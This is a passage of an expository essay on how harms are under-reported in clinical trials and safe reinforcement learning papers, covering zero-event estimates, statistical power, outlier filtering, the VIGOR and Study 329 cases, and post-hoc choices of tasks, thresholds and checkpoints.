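*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using upper bounds for the sake of caution. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate, based on everything already known, and updates it with the data. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations.

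The starting distribution is hard to choose, even when trying to assume nothing about the rate. One standard choice treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 0.98% after 100 episodes without a violation. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.50%. Experience with similar robots would be a better basis, but the inventor of a method and a sceptical buyer may interpret that experience differently. If a paper publishes the number of events and the number of trials, both can do their own calculation.

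### When finding no difference means little

Researchers usually choose the size of an experiment with its main benefit in mind. Suppose a new policy reaches an average of 33 goals per episode and the old one reaches 30, each with a standard deviation of 6. The new policy has a serious collision in 2% of episodes and the old one in 1%. A test with 128 episodes of each has about a 98% chance of finding a statistically significant gain in goals, but less than a 10% chance of detecting the doubled collision rate.

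A study's *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. The test would need about 2,300 episodes of each policy to have 80% power to detect the difference in collisions. An abstract based on the smaller test could usually report a significant improvement in performance and "no significant difference" in collisions, even though the new policy collides twice as often.

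Medical trials have the same problem. In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, an updated guideline on reporting harms in trials, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) warn that a trial with enough power to detect benefits may have too little to detect important differences in harm. One of their examples is a placebo-controlled trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, with more than 4,700 patients in each group. Pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, affected ten patients on the drug and seven on placebo. The risk was 1.43 times as high with albiglutide, but the 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 3.75, so the drug could have almost halved the risk or nearly quadrupled it. The trial found no significant difference in pancreatitis, which is not enough to conclude that the drug is as safe as placebo.

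To claim equal safety, researchers have to set a margin for harm and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it, just as they would for a loss of reward. If both policies have a true collision rate of 1% of episodes, showing with 80% power that the new one adds no more than half a percentage point takes about 6,200 episodes per policy. That is easy to run in a fast simulator, so researchers who use one have less excuse than those running clinical trials for leaving the question open.

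Some medical studies are designed around a possible harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* examined whether an inhaled painkiller damages the liver. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, the number they considered feasible within two years. If none of them had a liver event, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver events regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size to tell whether the number was higher than usual. A robot study in which some collisions are unavoidable needs a comparison for the same reason.

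### Relative and absolute differences

Severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, was less common with albiglutide. It affected 31 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 55 of 4,715 on placebo. The *relative risk* is the first proportion divided by the second, which comes to 0.56, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.87. The *risk difference* is the first proportion minus the second:

**0.66% − 1.17% = −0.51 percentage points**

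The drug cut the risk by 44%, or prevented about five cases per 1,000 patients. The percentage sounds much more impressive, although both figures describe the same 86 people. Injection-site reactions were more common with the drug, with 86 cases against 29, which is almost three times the risk and 12 extra cases per 1,000 patients. Neither the relative nor the absolute figures account for severity, and a sore arm is less serious than severe hypoglycaemia.

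Junqueira and colleagues recommend publishing both relative and absolute effects, but prefer the risk difference for rare events because relative risks can mislead. Relative risks can also be undefined when a group has no events. Nobody in either group developed thyroid cancer, so the relative risk would be zero divided by zero. The risk difference is zero, with an interval extending about one case per 1,000 patients in either direction.

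Safe-learning abstracts often give only a relative reduction, like the 74% cut in violations that Zhang and colleagues report as their best result. If the old method has a violation in half of its episodes, that cut prevents a violation in about one of every three episodes. If the old rate is one in 200, it prevents a violation in about one of every 270. A user might accept a large loss of reward for the first improvement but very little for the second.

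An absolute difference can also mislead readers who forget that small differences add up over many episodes. Half a percentage point amounts to 5,000 more harmful episodes in a million. The relative figure also helps readers whose environment is more dangerous than the benchmark, provided the method reduces risk by the same proportion there. Publishing the event count and number of episodes for each method lets readers calculate both figures.

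The unit of counting also matters. The albiglutide figures count patients who had at least one event, so someone with ten hypoglycaemic attacks counts once. This keeps the observations independent but doesn't show how often the attacks recurred. If the measure is average episode cost, a single very bad episode can dominate the average, as it does for policy B.

### Removing extreme values

Analysts sometimes delete values far from the average because they think these are probably errors. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the software library's documentation, does this with safety data. Its two figures each compare four methods on four tasks, showing the distribution of reward and cost over all training episodes, from five seeds and ten million steps. According to both captions, the data leave out points "over 3 standard deviations".

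The filter therefore applied to the rewards and costs of individual training episodes in these figures. The documentation doesn't state why the filter was used, how many points it removed, or whether each method and task had its own cutoff. The accompanying text uses the second figure to compare methods by their "Extremes", which it defines as the maximum constraint violation. But such a filter is most likely to remove the largest violations, so the figure may show only the largest violation that remained after filtering.

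A cutoff at three standard deviations removes about 0.3% of the points from data that follow a bell curve, which hardly changes the results. But safety data are often far from a bell curve. Policy B has an average cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 140, so the cutoff is 20 + 3 × 140 = 440. The filter removes every episode with a cost of 1,000, and B then appears to have caused no harm.

Suppose a share q of episodes are disasters with the same high cost, and the rest cost nothing. The cost of a disaster is then √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the average, which is more than three only if q is below 10%. A filter that removes episodes more than three standard deviations above the average would therefore remove every disaster if a policy had them in 9% of its episodes, but none if it had them in 11%. Filtering also makes worst-case measures such as CVaR unreliable, because they depend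 on the episodes it removes.

It is unclear whether the filter changed any of OmniSafe's conclusions. The documentation describes P3O as safer during training than PPO-Lagrangian, with fewer swings in cost. In the result tables that Ji and colleagues published in 2023, whose captions mention no filter, P3O's costs had a larger standard deviation than PPO-Lagrangian's on seven of the eight navigation tasks and a higher average on six. Those tables describe policies after training, so they don't directly contradict the documentation, but they suggest that the comparison should have included P3O's rare, high-cost episodes. The journal version, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), contains no result tables and refers readers to the online documentation for detailed results.

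A few huge values can make a plot hard to read, and a logarithmic scale solves that without deleting anything. If an extreme cost comes from a fault in the simulator, researchers have good reason to exclude it, but they should identify the fault, apply the same rule to every method and publish the results with and without the excluded episodes. A high cost alone isn't evidence of a fault, since it may be the kind of accident the experiment was meant to find.

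## How clinical trials came to under-report harms

Reports of clinical trials omit some harms because researchers delete extreme values they have already recorded. Other harms are never recorded because nobody asks the patients about them, and some are left out at the writing stage, when an author replaces a table with the words "well tolerated". Medical researchers have been measuring these omissions since the 1990s, often by comparing journal articles with fuller records of the same trials.

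### How much goes missing

The fullest record of a drug trial is usually the *clinical study report*, a long document that the company prepares for regulators. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that had compared journal articles with unpublished sources such as these reports, trial registries and manufacturers' data. A median of 46% of the articles contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents on the same trials. Some of the studies counted only complete information, so the remaining articles did not all omit harms.

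Eleven of the studies compared the number of events, and every one found more in the unpublished versions. Someone who read only the articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. For serious events, the range was 2% to 100%. Another of the 28 studies compared articles with company reports and found that the articles did not fully list 68% of the serious events and 93% of the fatal ones.

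These gaps had a modest effect on estimates of risk. Golder and colleagues compared the estimates from 20 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them. Three increases in risk became statistically significant and one stopped being significant, but most results kept their direction and significance.

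If a trial's published article omits the same proportion of harmful events from both groups, the relative risk stays the same. Suppose a harm affects 40 of 1,000 patients on a drug and 20 of 1,000 on placebo. The relative risk is 2, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 3.40. If the article omits half the events in each group, the relative risk is still 2, but the interval widens to 0.94 to 4.25 and now includes 1, which means equal risk. The absolute difference falls from 20 extra cases per 1,000 patients to 10. A doctor reading the article would underestimate both the strength of the evidence and the size of the problem.

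Golder and colleagues warn against concluding that unpublished data rarely matter. They had only 20 examples from thousands of meta-analyses of harms, and many of the original confidence intervals were so wide that new data could hardly contradict them. But their review may exaggerate the gap between published and unpublished reports of harms, because researchers who find a large difference between the two versions of a trial are more likely to publish it. Nearly all the evidence concerned drugs.

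Saini, Loke and colleagues (2014), in *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies*, examined 92 systematic reviews from the Cochrane Library, each of which gathers all the studies on a question. They identified the most important harm for each review and checked whether the included studies reported it fully. Of 931 studies, 705 (76%) did not. Among studies in 230 other reviews that focused on harms, the share was 47%. An earlier project had found that 31% of trials failed to report a review's main *benefit*.

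That comparison is somewhat unfair to the trials, since a reviewer can choose a harm that the trial never set out to measure. Saini and colleagues therefore examined 486 studies whose harm data were missing from a review. In 93 cases, the study had published the data in full and the reviewers had left them out. Saini and colleagues suspected selective reporting in 63% of the other 393. They based this judgement on the published articles and acknowledge that checking the trials' original plans would have improved it.

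Trial reports in prominent journals also omit information about harms. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 133 trial reports published in six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007. Although 89% mentioned adverse events, 27% had no information on severe ones and 48% didn't report how many patients had withdrawn because of an adverse event. Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides.

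John Ioannidis and Joseph Lau made some of the first measurements of how much space trial reports give to harms, in studies published in 1998 and 2001 that covered seven medical fields. They found that the names of the authors' institutions often took up more space than the harms. Turner, Singh and colleagues repeated the measurement in *An evaluation of the completeness of safety reporting* (2011), using 205 trials of complementary treatments such as acupuncture and fish oil. In 69% of the reports, the authors' affiliations took up more words than harms did, and 79 reports didn't mention harms at all.

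### Where harms drop out

Trials often don't look for harms, especially when the treatment isn't a drug. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues cite a review of 249 trials of exercise for chronic back pain, only 12 of which measured any adverse events systematically. The paper on one physical therapy trial stated that no data on adverse events had been collected, yet its chart of what happened to the participants included 20 deaths. Those deaths were adverse events, even if they had nothing to do with the therapy.

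Some researchers go further and report that no adverse events occurred, as they did in 31 of the 205 trials in Turner and colleagues' sample. This is hard to believe if they looked carefully. In a trial of paracetamol for back pain, even among patients on placebo, about 20% reported an adverse event. The median trial in Turner and colleagues' sample had 63 participants. If each had a 20% chance of an adverse event, the probability of there being none would be 0.8⁶³, or less than one in a million. If each had a 5% chance, the probability would still be only 4%.

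The answers also depend on how researchers ask. An open question, such as "Has anything unusual happened since your last visit?", may produce different results from a checklist of symptoms. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials from four leading journals in which 28% gave no details of how researchers had collected harm data.

**Researchers may check for harms at the wrong time.** Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause an immune reaction that makes clots more likely. The reaction appears between five and 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers checked surgical patients for it only during the first five days after their operations. Researchers reviewing the evidence excluded the trial because the reaction hadn't had time to develop. Short trials can also miss other harms that build up slowly.

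Counting adverse events over the wrong period can also make a treatment look more harmful than it is. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues point out that many drug trials combine adverse events from the treatment and follow-up periods, so their totals include some that happened after the drug had left the patient's body.

**A trial can under-report side effects by excluding the most sensitive patients before the count begins.** In some trials, researchers give everyone the drug for a short *run-in period*, exclude those who react badly, and then randomly assign the rest to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients become dizzy during the run-in and leave. Half of the remaining 920 continue on the drug, and nine of those 460 become dizzy. The trial reports dizziness in 2% of patients on the drug, but a new patient's risk is almost 10% once the 8% who left during the run-in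 are counted.

The trial's figure is accurate for patients who already tolerate the drug, but it misleads a doctor who is deciding whether to start someone on it. Junqueira and colleagues cite a survey of 470 trials from 2014 in which only 25 had a run-in period. Of those 25, 23 reported it incompletely, mostly by not describing the excluded patients.

Patients also drop out after random assignment, sometimes because the treatment harmed them, and researchers may then have no further data on them. Those who remain tend to tolerate the treatment, so a harm rate calculated from their time on the drug can be too low.

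**Grouping severe events with milder ones can hide them.** Patients describe symptoms in their own words, and trial staff sort these descriptions into standard categories before analysing them. Junqueira and colleagues cite combining migraine with headache, and bleeding with bruising, as examples. Suppose that among 200 patients taking a drug, ten have migraines and 30 have milder headaches. Among 200 on placebo, two have migraines and 38 have milder headaches. A table with a single row for headache would show 40 in each group and hide the fivefold difference in migraines.

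Grouping symptoms can hide a harm, but when several rare symptoms have the same biological cause, it can also reveal a pattern that no single symptom would show. Readers can judge which has happened only if the researchers state how they formed the groups and whether they did so before seeing the results.

**The event falls below a frequency cut-off.** Some articles list only harms that affected at least 5% of participants. Such a rule is most likely to remove the rarest harms, which include some of the worst. In the albiglutide trial described earlier, it would have left only one of the 17 kinds of harm reported, kidney impairment. It would have removed both the increase in injection-site reactions and the drop in severe low blood sugar.

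An investigator may leave an event out of the reported harms after deciding that the treatment didn't cause it. For example, if a patient on a new drug has a heart attack, the investigator may blame smoking. In 89% of the 184 drug trials, the report didn't state who made these decisions. The judgement is often difficult, and an investigator who knows which treatment the patient received may be biased.

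In a randomised trial, comparing the totals in each group is a better way to find out whether a drug causes harm than judging each case separately. Smoking should cause about as many heart attacks in one group as in the other, so if the drug group has many more, that is evidence that the drug causes some of them, even if every case has another plausible explanation. Readers lose that evidence if the article includes only the events that investigators blamed on the treatment. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues still want judgements about what caused serious events, partly because a list of everything that happened can overstate the harm. Junqueira and colleagues would let authors include such judgements, provided they also report the events considered unrelated.

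**Authors call a treatment "safe and well tolerated".** Junqueira and colleagues object to the word "safe" because readers may take it to mean that the treatment causes no harm. It could also mean that the researchers or the company thought the benefits outweighed the harms, at least under the conditions of the trial. Either way, readers get a conclusion without the numbers behind it. Patient representatives who helped write the guideline similarly felt that the term "side effect" played down harms.

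"Well tolerated" is equally vague. Hopewell and colleagues quote the report of a trial of three drug regimens for preventing malaria in pregnancy. The report described all three as well tolerated, but it also gave figures. Among women visited at home in the first three days after treatment, 15 of 410 on one of the newer regimens were dizzy, compared with none of 384 on the older one. Thirteen women on the newer regimen vomited, compared with one on the older. A woman choosing between the drugs might find these differences acceptable, but she could not judge them from the phrase alone.

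The objection also applies to safe reinforcement learning. "Safe" there usually means that a method meets a stated cost threshold, which is more precise than the word's use in many medical abstracts. But someone who reads only the abstract is unlikely to guess how much harm the threshold allows.

### VIGOR and the three missing heart attacks

Rofecoxib is an anti-inflammatory painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial's main purpose was to compare the drugs' effects on the stomach and gut (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*), so the benefit Merck hoped to show was itself a reduction in harm.

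The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, the article reported 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and a relative risk of 4.25, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 17.4. A Merck memo that emerged in a lawsuit five years later showed there had been 20. At least two of the article's authors had known about the other three for four and a half months before publication. Including them raises the relative risk to 5.0, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.1.

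Curfman and colleagues, who edited the journal, responded by publicly warning that inaccurate data raised concern about some of the article's conclusions. Merck defended the article in a statement reported by the trade magazine MM+M. The company said the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date chosen in advance and did not materially change the conclusions. It also said it had disclosed them to the US drug regulator, the FDA, in 2000, and that they had been presented at a public meeting in 2001.

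Merck's defence is partly convincing. A fixed cut-off stops researchers from choosing the date that gives the most convenient result, which is a good reason to keep to it in the main analysis. The published figures already showed a large increase in heart attacks, and the three extra cases changed the ratio only modestly. It also isn't suspicious that all three patients were taking rofecoxib, because about 81% of the heart attacks in the published figures happened in that group. At that rate, three further cases would all fall there by chance about 53% of the time.

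Researchers in the VIGOR trial stopped counting heart attacks earlier than they stopped counting stomach events. Between the two cut-off dates, they continued to collect evidence on the outcome where rofecoxib was expected to do better, but didn't count any heart attacks. Choosing both dates in advance doesn't remove that imbalance, and a cut-off for the main analysis doesn't prevent authors from mentioning later events in a separate sentence.

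Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that people outside Merck learned of the extra events only six months after publication. He said one could argue they didn't need to know, because the events were not part of the predefined study. By that argument, the analysis plan limits what investigators should be told about their own patients. Merck also had a commercial interest in how the results looked. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes an aggressive marketing campaign for Vioxx in the same year, when the company also asked the FDA to approve it for rheumatoid arthritis.

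### Study 329 and its reanalysis

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was effective and safe.

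A medical communications company had prepared the drafts. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, its writer worked from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's report, had limited input from the named authors, and was credited in the small print with "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

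In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial under an initiative that invites outside researchers to correct misreported trials when the sponsor doesn't. They followed the original plan, which named two primary outcomes. On one, a standard depression score, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The plan had defined a difference of four points as large enough to matter to patients. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

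The 2001 article based its positive conclusion on four outcomes that were not in the plan, the only ones it reported as significant. The company's internal report had compared 28 outcomes for each drug. If a drug has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 28 will appear significant is 76%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower. According to the internal report, the company added the four outcomes about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm this, but did not receive one.

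The reported harms changed because the reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues classified some events differently. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the reanalysis used the original case report forms, on which trial staff had recorded each patient's symptoms, for 34% of the participants. Le Noury and colleagues judged that some events the original researchers had classified as "mood lability" should have been classified as suicidality, which is more serious. They concluded that paroxetine increased serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and that imipramine increased heart problems.

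Golder and colleagues included this reanalysis in their review, and it shows that reclassifying events can raise or lower counts. Among the 24 comparisons of specific harms they found, the published count was higher in only three, all from Study 329 and all concerning digestive or neurological events. One likely reason is that moving an event to a different heading lowers the count under the old one. Readers who compare only the totals may not notice that a symptom has moved from a mild category to a serious one.

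The new classification also involved judgement. The original plan didn't specify a coding dictionary, the list of standard terms used to classify symptoms, so both teams had to choose one. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that David Healy, one of the two who analysed the harms, had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. A law firm had paid another team member, Jon Jureidini, for expert analysis in a class action about Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that readers might suspect them of bias, and made their data available so that others could check the work. GSK denied that the 2001 article was false, fraudulent or misleading, and said it reflected the investigators' "honestly-held views".

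Whatever either side's motives, the main depression results failed the test the company had set, and anyone with access to the data can repeat the calculation. The exact number of suicidal events is less certain because it depends on how one interprets the forms. More than a decade later, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, still describe safety reporting in trials for this age group as incomplete.

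### Concealment, weak design and lack of space

Some researchers hide harms on purpose. Saini and colleagues quote one who found more harm among patients given the active treatment. "We ditched it because we weren't expecting it", the researcher said, adding that the team had worried about how the data would affect readers' understanding of the findings. The researcher may have had no financial motive, since someone who believes in a treatment may see an unexpected harm as a distraction from the real result.

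It is hard to tell how often researchers leave out harms deliberately. Saini and colleagues' figure of 63% includes many studies in which the researchers had probably measured a harm but never mentioned it, and readers can't tell why from the articles. Researchers in many of the studies that Golder and colleagues reviewed could not explain the differences they found either. Possible causes include careless copying, changes requested by journal reviewers, and deliberate selection.

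Commercial pressure can't fully explain under-reporting, since trials of exercise and talking therapies have some of the worst records. In Turner and colleagues' sample, the odds of adequate harm reporting were 2.5 times as high in industry-funded trials as in other trials. This difference could be due to chance (the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 6.32), but it doesn't support the idea that companies were mainly responsible in that field. Weak design is a better explanation where researchers assume a treatment is harmless and so don't ask about harms. Releasing data from such trials would not help, because the researchers never collected data on harms.

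Trials can also miss harms because their samples are small. If a trial with 63 participants gives the treatment to 31 of them, a harm that affects one patient in 20 has a 20% chance of affecting none of those treated. Harms that do appear may still go unreported. *Managing the incidence of selective reporting bias* cites evidence that the odds of publication are two to four times as high for significant outcomes as for others. Rare harms seldom reach significance in a trial designed to detect a benefit, so a preference for significant results will keep many of them from being published even if nobody is trying to make the treatment look safe.

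The original records can sometimes help distinguish between these explanations. Hopewell and colleagues cite a reanalysis of patient data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, which found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. The trials had recorded those harms, so poor detection can't explain why the reports left them out. Showing intent would require further evidence, such as e-mails, drafts or an interview.

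Lack of space is the most innocent explanation for leaving recorded events out of an article, since a large drug trial can produce hundreds of different symptoms and a journal may allow only a few tables. But it explains a brief summary of harms better than it explains not mentioning them at all, and authors can put the full list in an online supplement. Only seven of the 205 trials that Turner and colleagues examined directed readers to any further data on harms.

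## Choices made after the runs that can make a method look safe

Clinical researchers can record a harm during a trial and then leave it out of the article. Safe-learning researchers can similarly make a result look better by choosing which tasks, thresholds and policies to present. Some of these choices should come before the experiment, since a Lagrangian method can't train without a threshold. But when a training run takes minutes, a researcher can look at the result, change the choice and run again.

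Published results show that these choices can change which method looks best, but rarely show why an author made a particular one. Many of the clearest cases are known only because the authors disclosed them.

### Tasks

CPO's results in Safety Gym depend heavily on the robot. With Point, as shown earlier, it matched PPO's return with far less violation. With the four-legged Doggo, Ray and colleagues found that it earned 55% of PPO's return and exceeded the threshold by slightly more than PPO did. A paper that tested only Point would make CPO look safer with almost no loss of return, while one that tested only Doggo would make it look worse than PPO, which ignores the safety constraint. CPO also complied with the constraint less well than Lagrangian methods did, which contradicts the paper that introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues inferred that the tasks in that paper had been easier, although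 they had also left out one of CPO's original components.

The win counts Tomilin and colleagues published for CRAX can be split the same way. In the nine settings with the Goal, Push and robot-arm tasks, FOCOPS won five and P3O won one. In the 12 settings where a robot has to walk, P3O won seven and FOCOPS won none. The inventor of either method could report only the tasks that favour it. One of P3O's wins, on the hardest level of Spider Lift, had a return of 0.1. Plain PPO got 15.6 there while breaking the constraint, so P3O won only because no safe method had learned the task.

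Authors can also make a method look safe by including tasks where the constraint has no effect. In CRAX, even unconstrained PPO stayed under the threshold on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at Level 1, with average costs of 20.2 and 15.0, and on Walker Pathway at Level 2. PPOSauté passed these three settings and three others, all on the robot-arm task. Without the first three, its share of safe settings falls from 25% to 14%.

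Whether a constraint matters also depends on the learning algorithm. SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, exceeded the threshold on Humanoid Height at Level 1. Passing that task is therefore some evidence that the constraint works in a method built on SAC, but not in one built on PPO. This is another reason for authors to test their own method with the constraint switched off.

### The threshold

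In Safety Gym, the designer chooses the cost threshold. An author who departs from the usual 25 may have a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the author also tried other values.

Even a small change to the pass mark can matter, because methods that use most of their permitted cost finish very close to the limit. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had the highest return of any constrained method, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian won instead, with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If the pass mark for all 24 CRAX settings were 26, with the same trained policies, CRPO's share of safe settings would rise from 58% to 79%, and its wins from three to five. FOCOPS would drop from six wins to five and PPO-Lagrangian from two to one. The results for a pass mark of 26 are a recalculation from the published averages, and nobody is known to have moved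 a pass mark to make a method look safe.

Choosing thresholds after seeing results can also make a comparison fairer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) gives each method a different safety limit so that all of them reach similar safety by the end of training, which lets readers compare task performance at roughly equal risk. But an author could also pick a limit that favors one method over its rivals, so a paper that sets limits this way has to state its aim and list every limit tried.

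### Checkpoints and training length

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. If authors save several checkpoints for a method and report the best one, chance favors that method. *SafeBranch* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It trains a model that takes images and text as input to plan household tasks for a simulated robot, and measures the share of 32 tasks that the robot completes safely. In the full method, the model first imitates safe actions in a supervised warm-up, then learns from pairs of safe and unsafe actions.

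| Method | Best checkpoint | Step 30 | Step 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBranch | 28.1% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| SafeBranch without the warm-up | 25.0% | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| Warm-up only | 21.9% | 21.9% | 15.6% |

When each method is represented by its best checkpoint, as in the paper's main results, SafeBranch leads the second method by nine tasks to eight. At step 90, it comes last. Step 90 isn't a neutral choice either, because SafeBranch had already been through the warm-up when the step count began.

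The paper discloses that the same 32 tasks were used to choose the checkpoints and report the results, and that each method had only one seed. If SafeBranch's true success rate were 15% at all seven of its checkpoints and the seven test results were independent, the best result would average 24%. Real checkpoints share tasks and training history, so the bias is probably smaller. Results on two larger sets of modified tasks, which were not used to choose the checkpoint, are better evidence. On those sets, SafeBranch safely completed 35.5% and 46.9% of tasks, compared with 30.6% and 39.1% for the better of two versions trained on the same pairs with a different objective.

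*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures the same effect on accuracy in mathematics and coding. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test, instead of using a fixed length of training, added 1.98 percentage points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. So the selection didn't create the new methods' advantage, though it reversed several differences of less than a point. The paper states that most work in its field doesn't specify its selection rule. It doesn't measure safety, where the effect could be larger if a policy's safety varies widely during training.

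Some methods leave less room for this kind of selection. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) adds a final layer to the policy that replaces any inadmissible action with the nearest admissible one. If the paper's assumptions hold, including exact knowledge of how the robot moves, every policy with that layer is safe. Choosing a checkpoint after the runs could then inflate the reported reward but not the safety result.

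Training length has a similar effect. In CRAX's tuning experiments on Point Push, PPOPID had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian after 300 million steps, 31.4 against 25.3. With the same settings and 500 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return, 32.1 against 20.8. Either length would have seemed reasonable. But each figure comes from three seeds, so chance may explain the reversal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends choosing the length to suit the question, such as early learning or the best policy a method can reach, instead of copying it from earlier work. Readers could check that choice more easily if authors explained it before training.

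### The settings of rival methods

The best-documented effect in CRAX, mentioned earlier, came from lowering the *clip*, a general PPO setting, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised three constrained methods' returns on Point Push to about 81. Tomilin and colleagues had taken the default of 0.3 from software tuned for unconstrained walking.

FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, had a return of 50.3 in the same experiment and dropped from first place to last. Tuning one of its settings in a longer experiment raised its return only to 71.2. Of the three improved methods, only PPO-Lagrangian finished under the threshold, with a cost of 24.9. PPOPID and P3O were just over it, at 25.1 and 25.9.

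The main results still use a clip of 0.3, and in them FOCOPS won Point Push at all three levels, half of its six wins. Tomilin and colleagues disclose the effect in the main text, but a reader who looks only at the win counts will miss it. They tested the lower clip only at Level 1, so FOCOPS might have kept its Point Push wins at the other two levels.

Giving every method the same settings sounds fair, but it doesn't solve the problem. The *entropy coefficient* rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore. Tomilin and colleagues tried several values on Point Push, with three seeds each:

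| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian: return (cost) | FOCOPS: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 (24.6) | 53.5 (26.4) |
| 0.005 | 25.3 (24.6) | 50.3 (24.2) |
| 0.02 | 70.1 (25.0) | 29.3 (24.8) |

With the setting at 0.005, FOCOPS earns twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but at 0.02 it earns less than half as much. An author could publish only the first result and truthfully state that both methods used identical settings. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs and then use the best settings found for each. Ray and colleagues tuned their methods by hand and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each method could do.

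Authors can also wait until they have seen the results to choose which rival method to feature in the main comparison. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which studies rules extracted from trained policies, discloses that its main comparator was chosen this way, so readers can discount the comparison. It is unknown how often authors do this without disclosing it, or how often they tune a new method more carefully than its rivals.

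### The safety measure and the appendix

A paper that defines its own safety measure can leave out the period when its method was most dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) counts violations only among policy updates close to the threshold, and allows a soft margin before counting one. This suits its stated purpose of testing how well an update rule keeps to the limit. But method X from the earlier example could have no violations on this measure, because its early episode cost of 100 is far from the threshold of 25. The violation frequency that Belouadah and colleagues used would also miss X's early violations, since it begins counting late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) instead plots the running total of violations over all of training, averaged over ten seeds.

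Total cost, a standard measure, can mislead because a low total may only reflect short episodes. Eckel and colleagues point out that a one-legged robot with a speed limit might learn to end episodes early. An author who noticed this could still report only the low total.

Authors may also be able to choose whether to report results from training or from a separate evaluation. Ramanujam and colleagues flagged a gap between the two if it was more than 100 in absolute terms and more than 30% in relative terms. In six of the eight cases they discuss in detail, at least one method had such a gap in cost. P3O did in four cases and FOCOPS did in three. Their rule misses some gaps that would matter to a user, such as a cost of 20 in training and 110 in evaluation, where only the training cost is within their budget of 25.

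Even careful papers can be unclear about whether their results come from training or evaluation. The main text of the CRAX paper describes its scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but an appendix describes the reported reward and cost as totals from training episodes.

A result moved to an appendix is still reported, but fewer readers see it. In *SafeBranch*, a separate model that checks the robot's plan at every step made the robot safer than the new method did on all three sets of tasks. On the original 32 tasks, the checker raised the share completed safely to 40.6%, compared with 28.1% for SafeBranch. The paper puts the checker's results in an appendix instead of the main table, explaining that the checker is expensive to run. SafeBranch does avoid that expense, since it needs no checker once trained, but a user who cares more about safety than running costs would want both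 results in the same table.

The CRAX paper puts its figures on violations during training in an appendix, and Ramanujam and colleagues do the same with standard deviations. Neither placement is evidence of an attempt to mislead. None of these papers measured how placement affects what readers believe.

### What nobody seems to have counted

No one appears to have published a count of how often safe-learning papers report training cost, the number of seeds, confidence intervals or the reason for their threshold. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It surveys 72 papers from January 2017 to August 2022, selected from 418 unique results across six databases. It records the kinds of risk the papers dealt with, their fields and their techniques, but not how they reported their results. So the cases described here show what can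 happen, but not how often it does.

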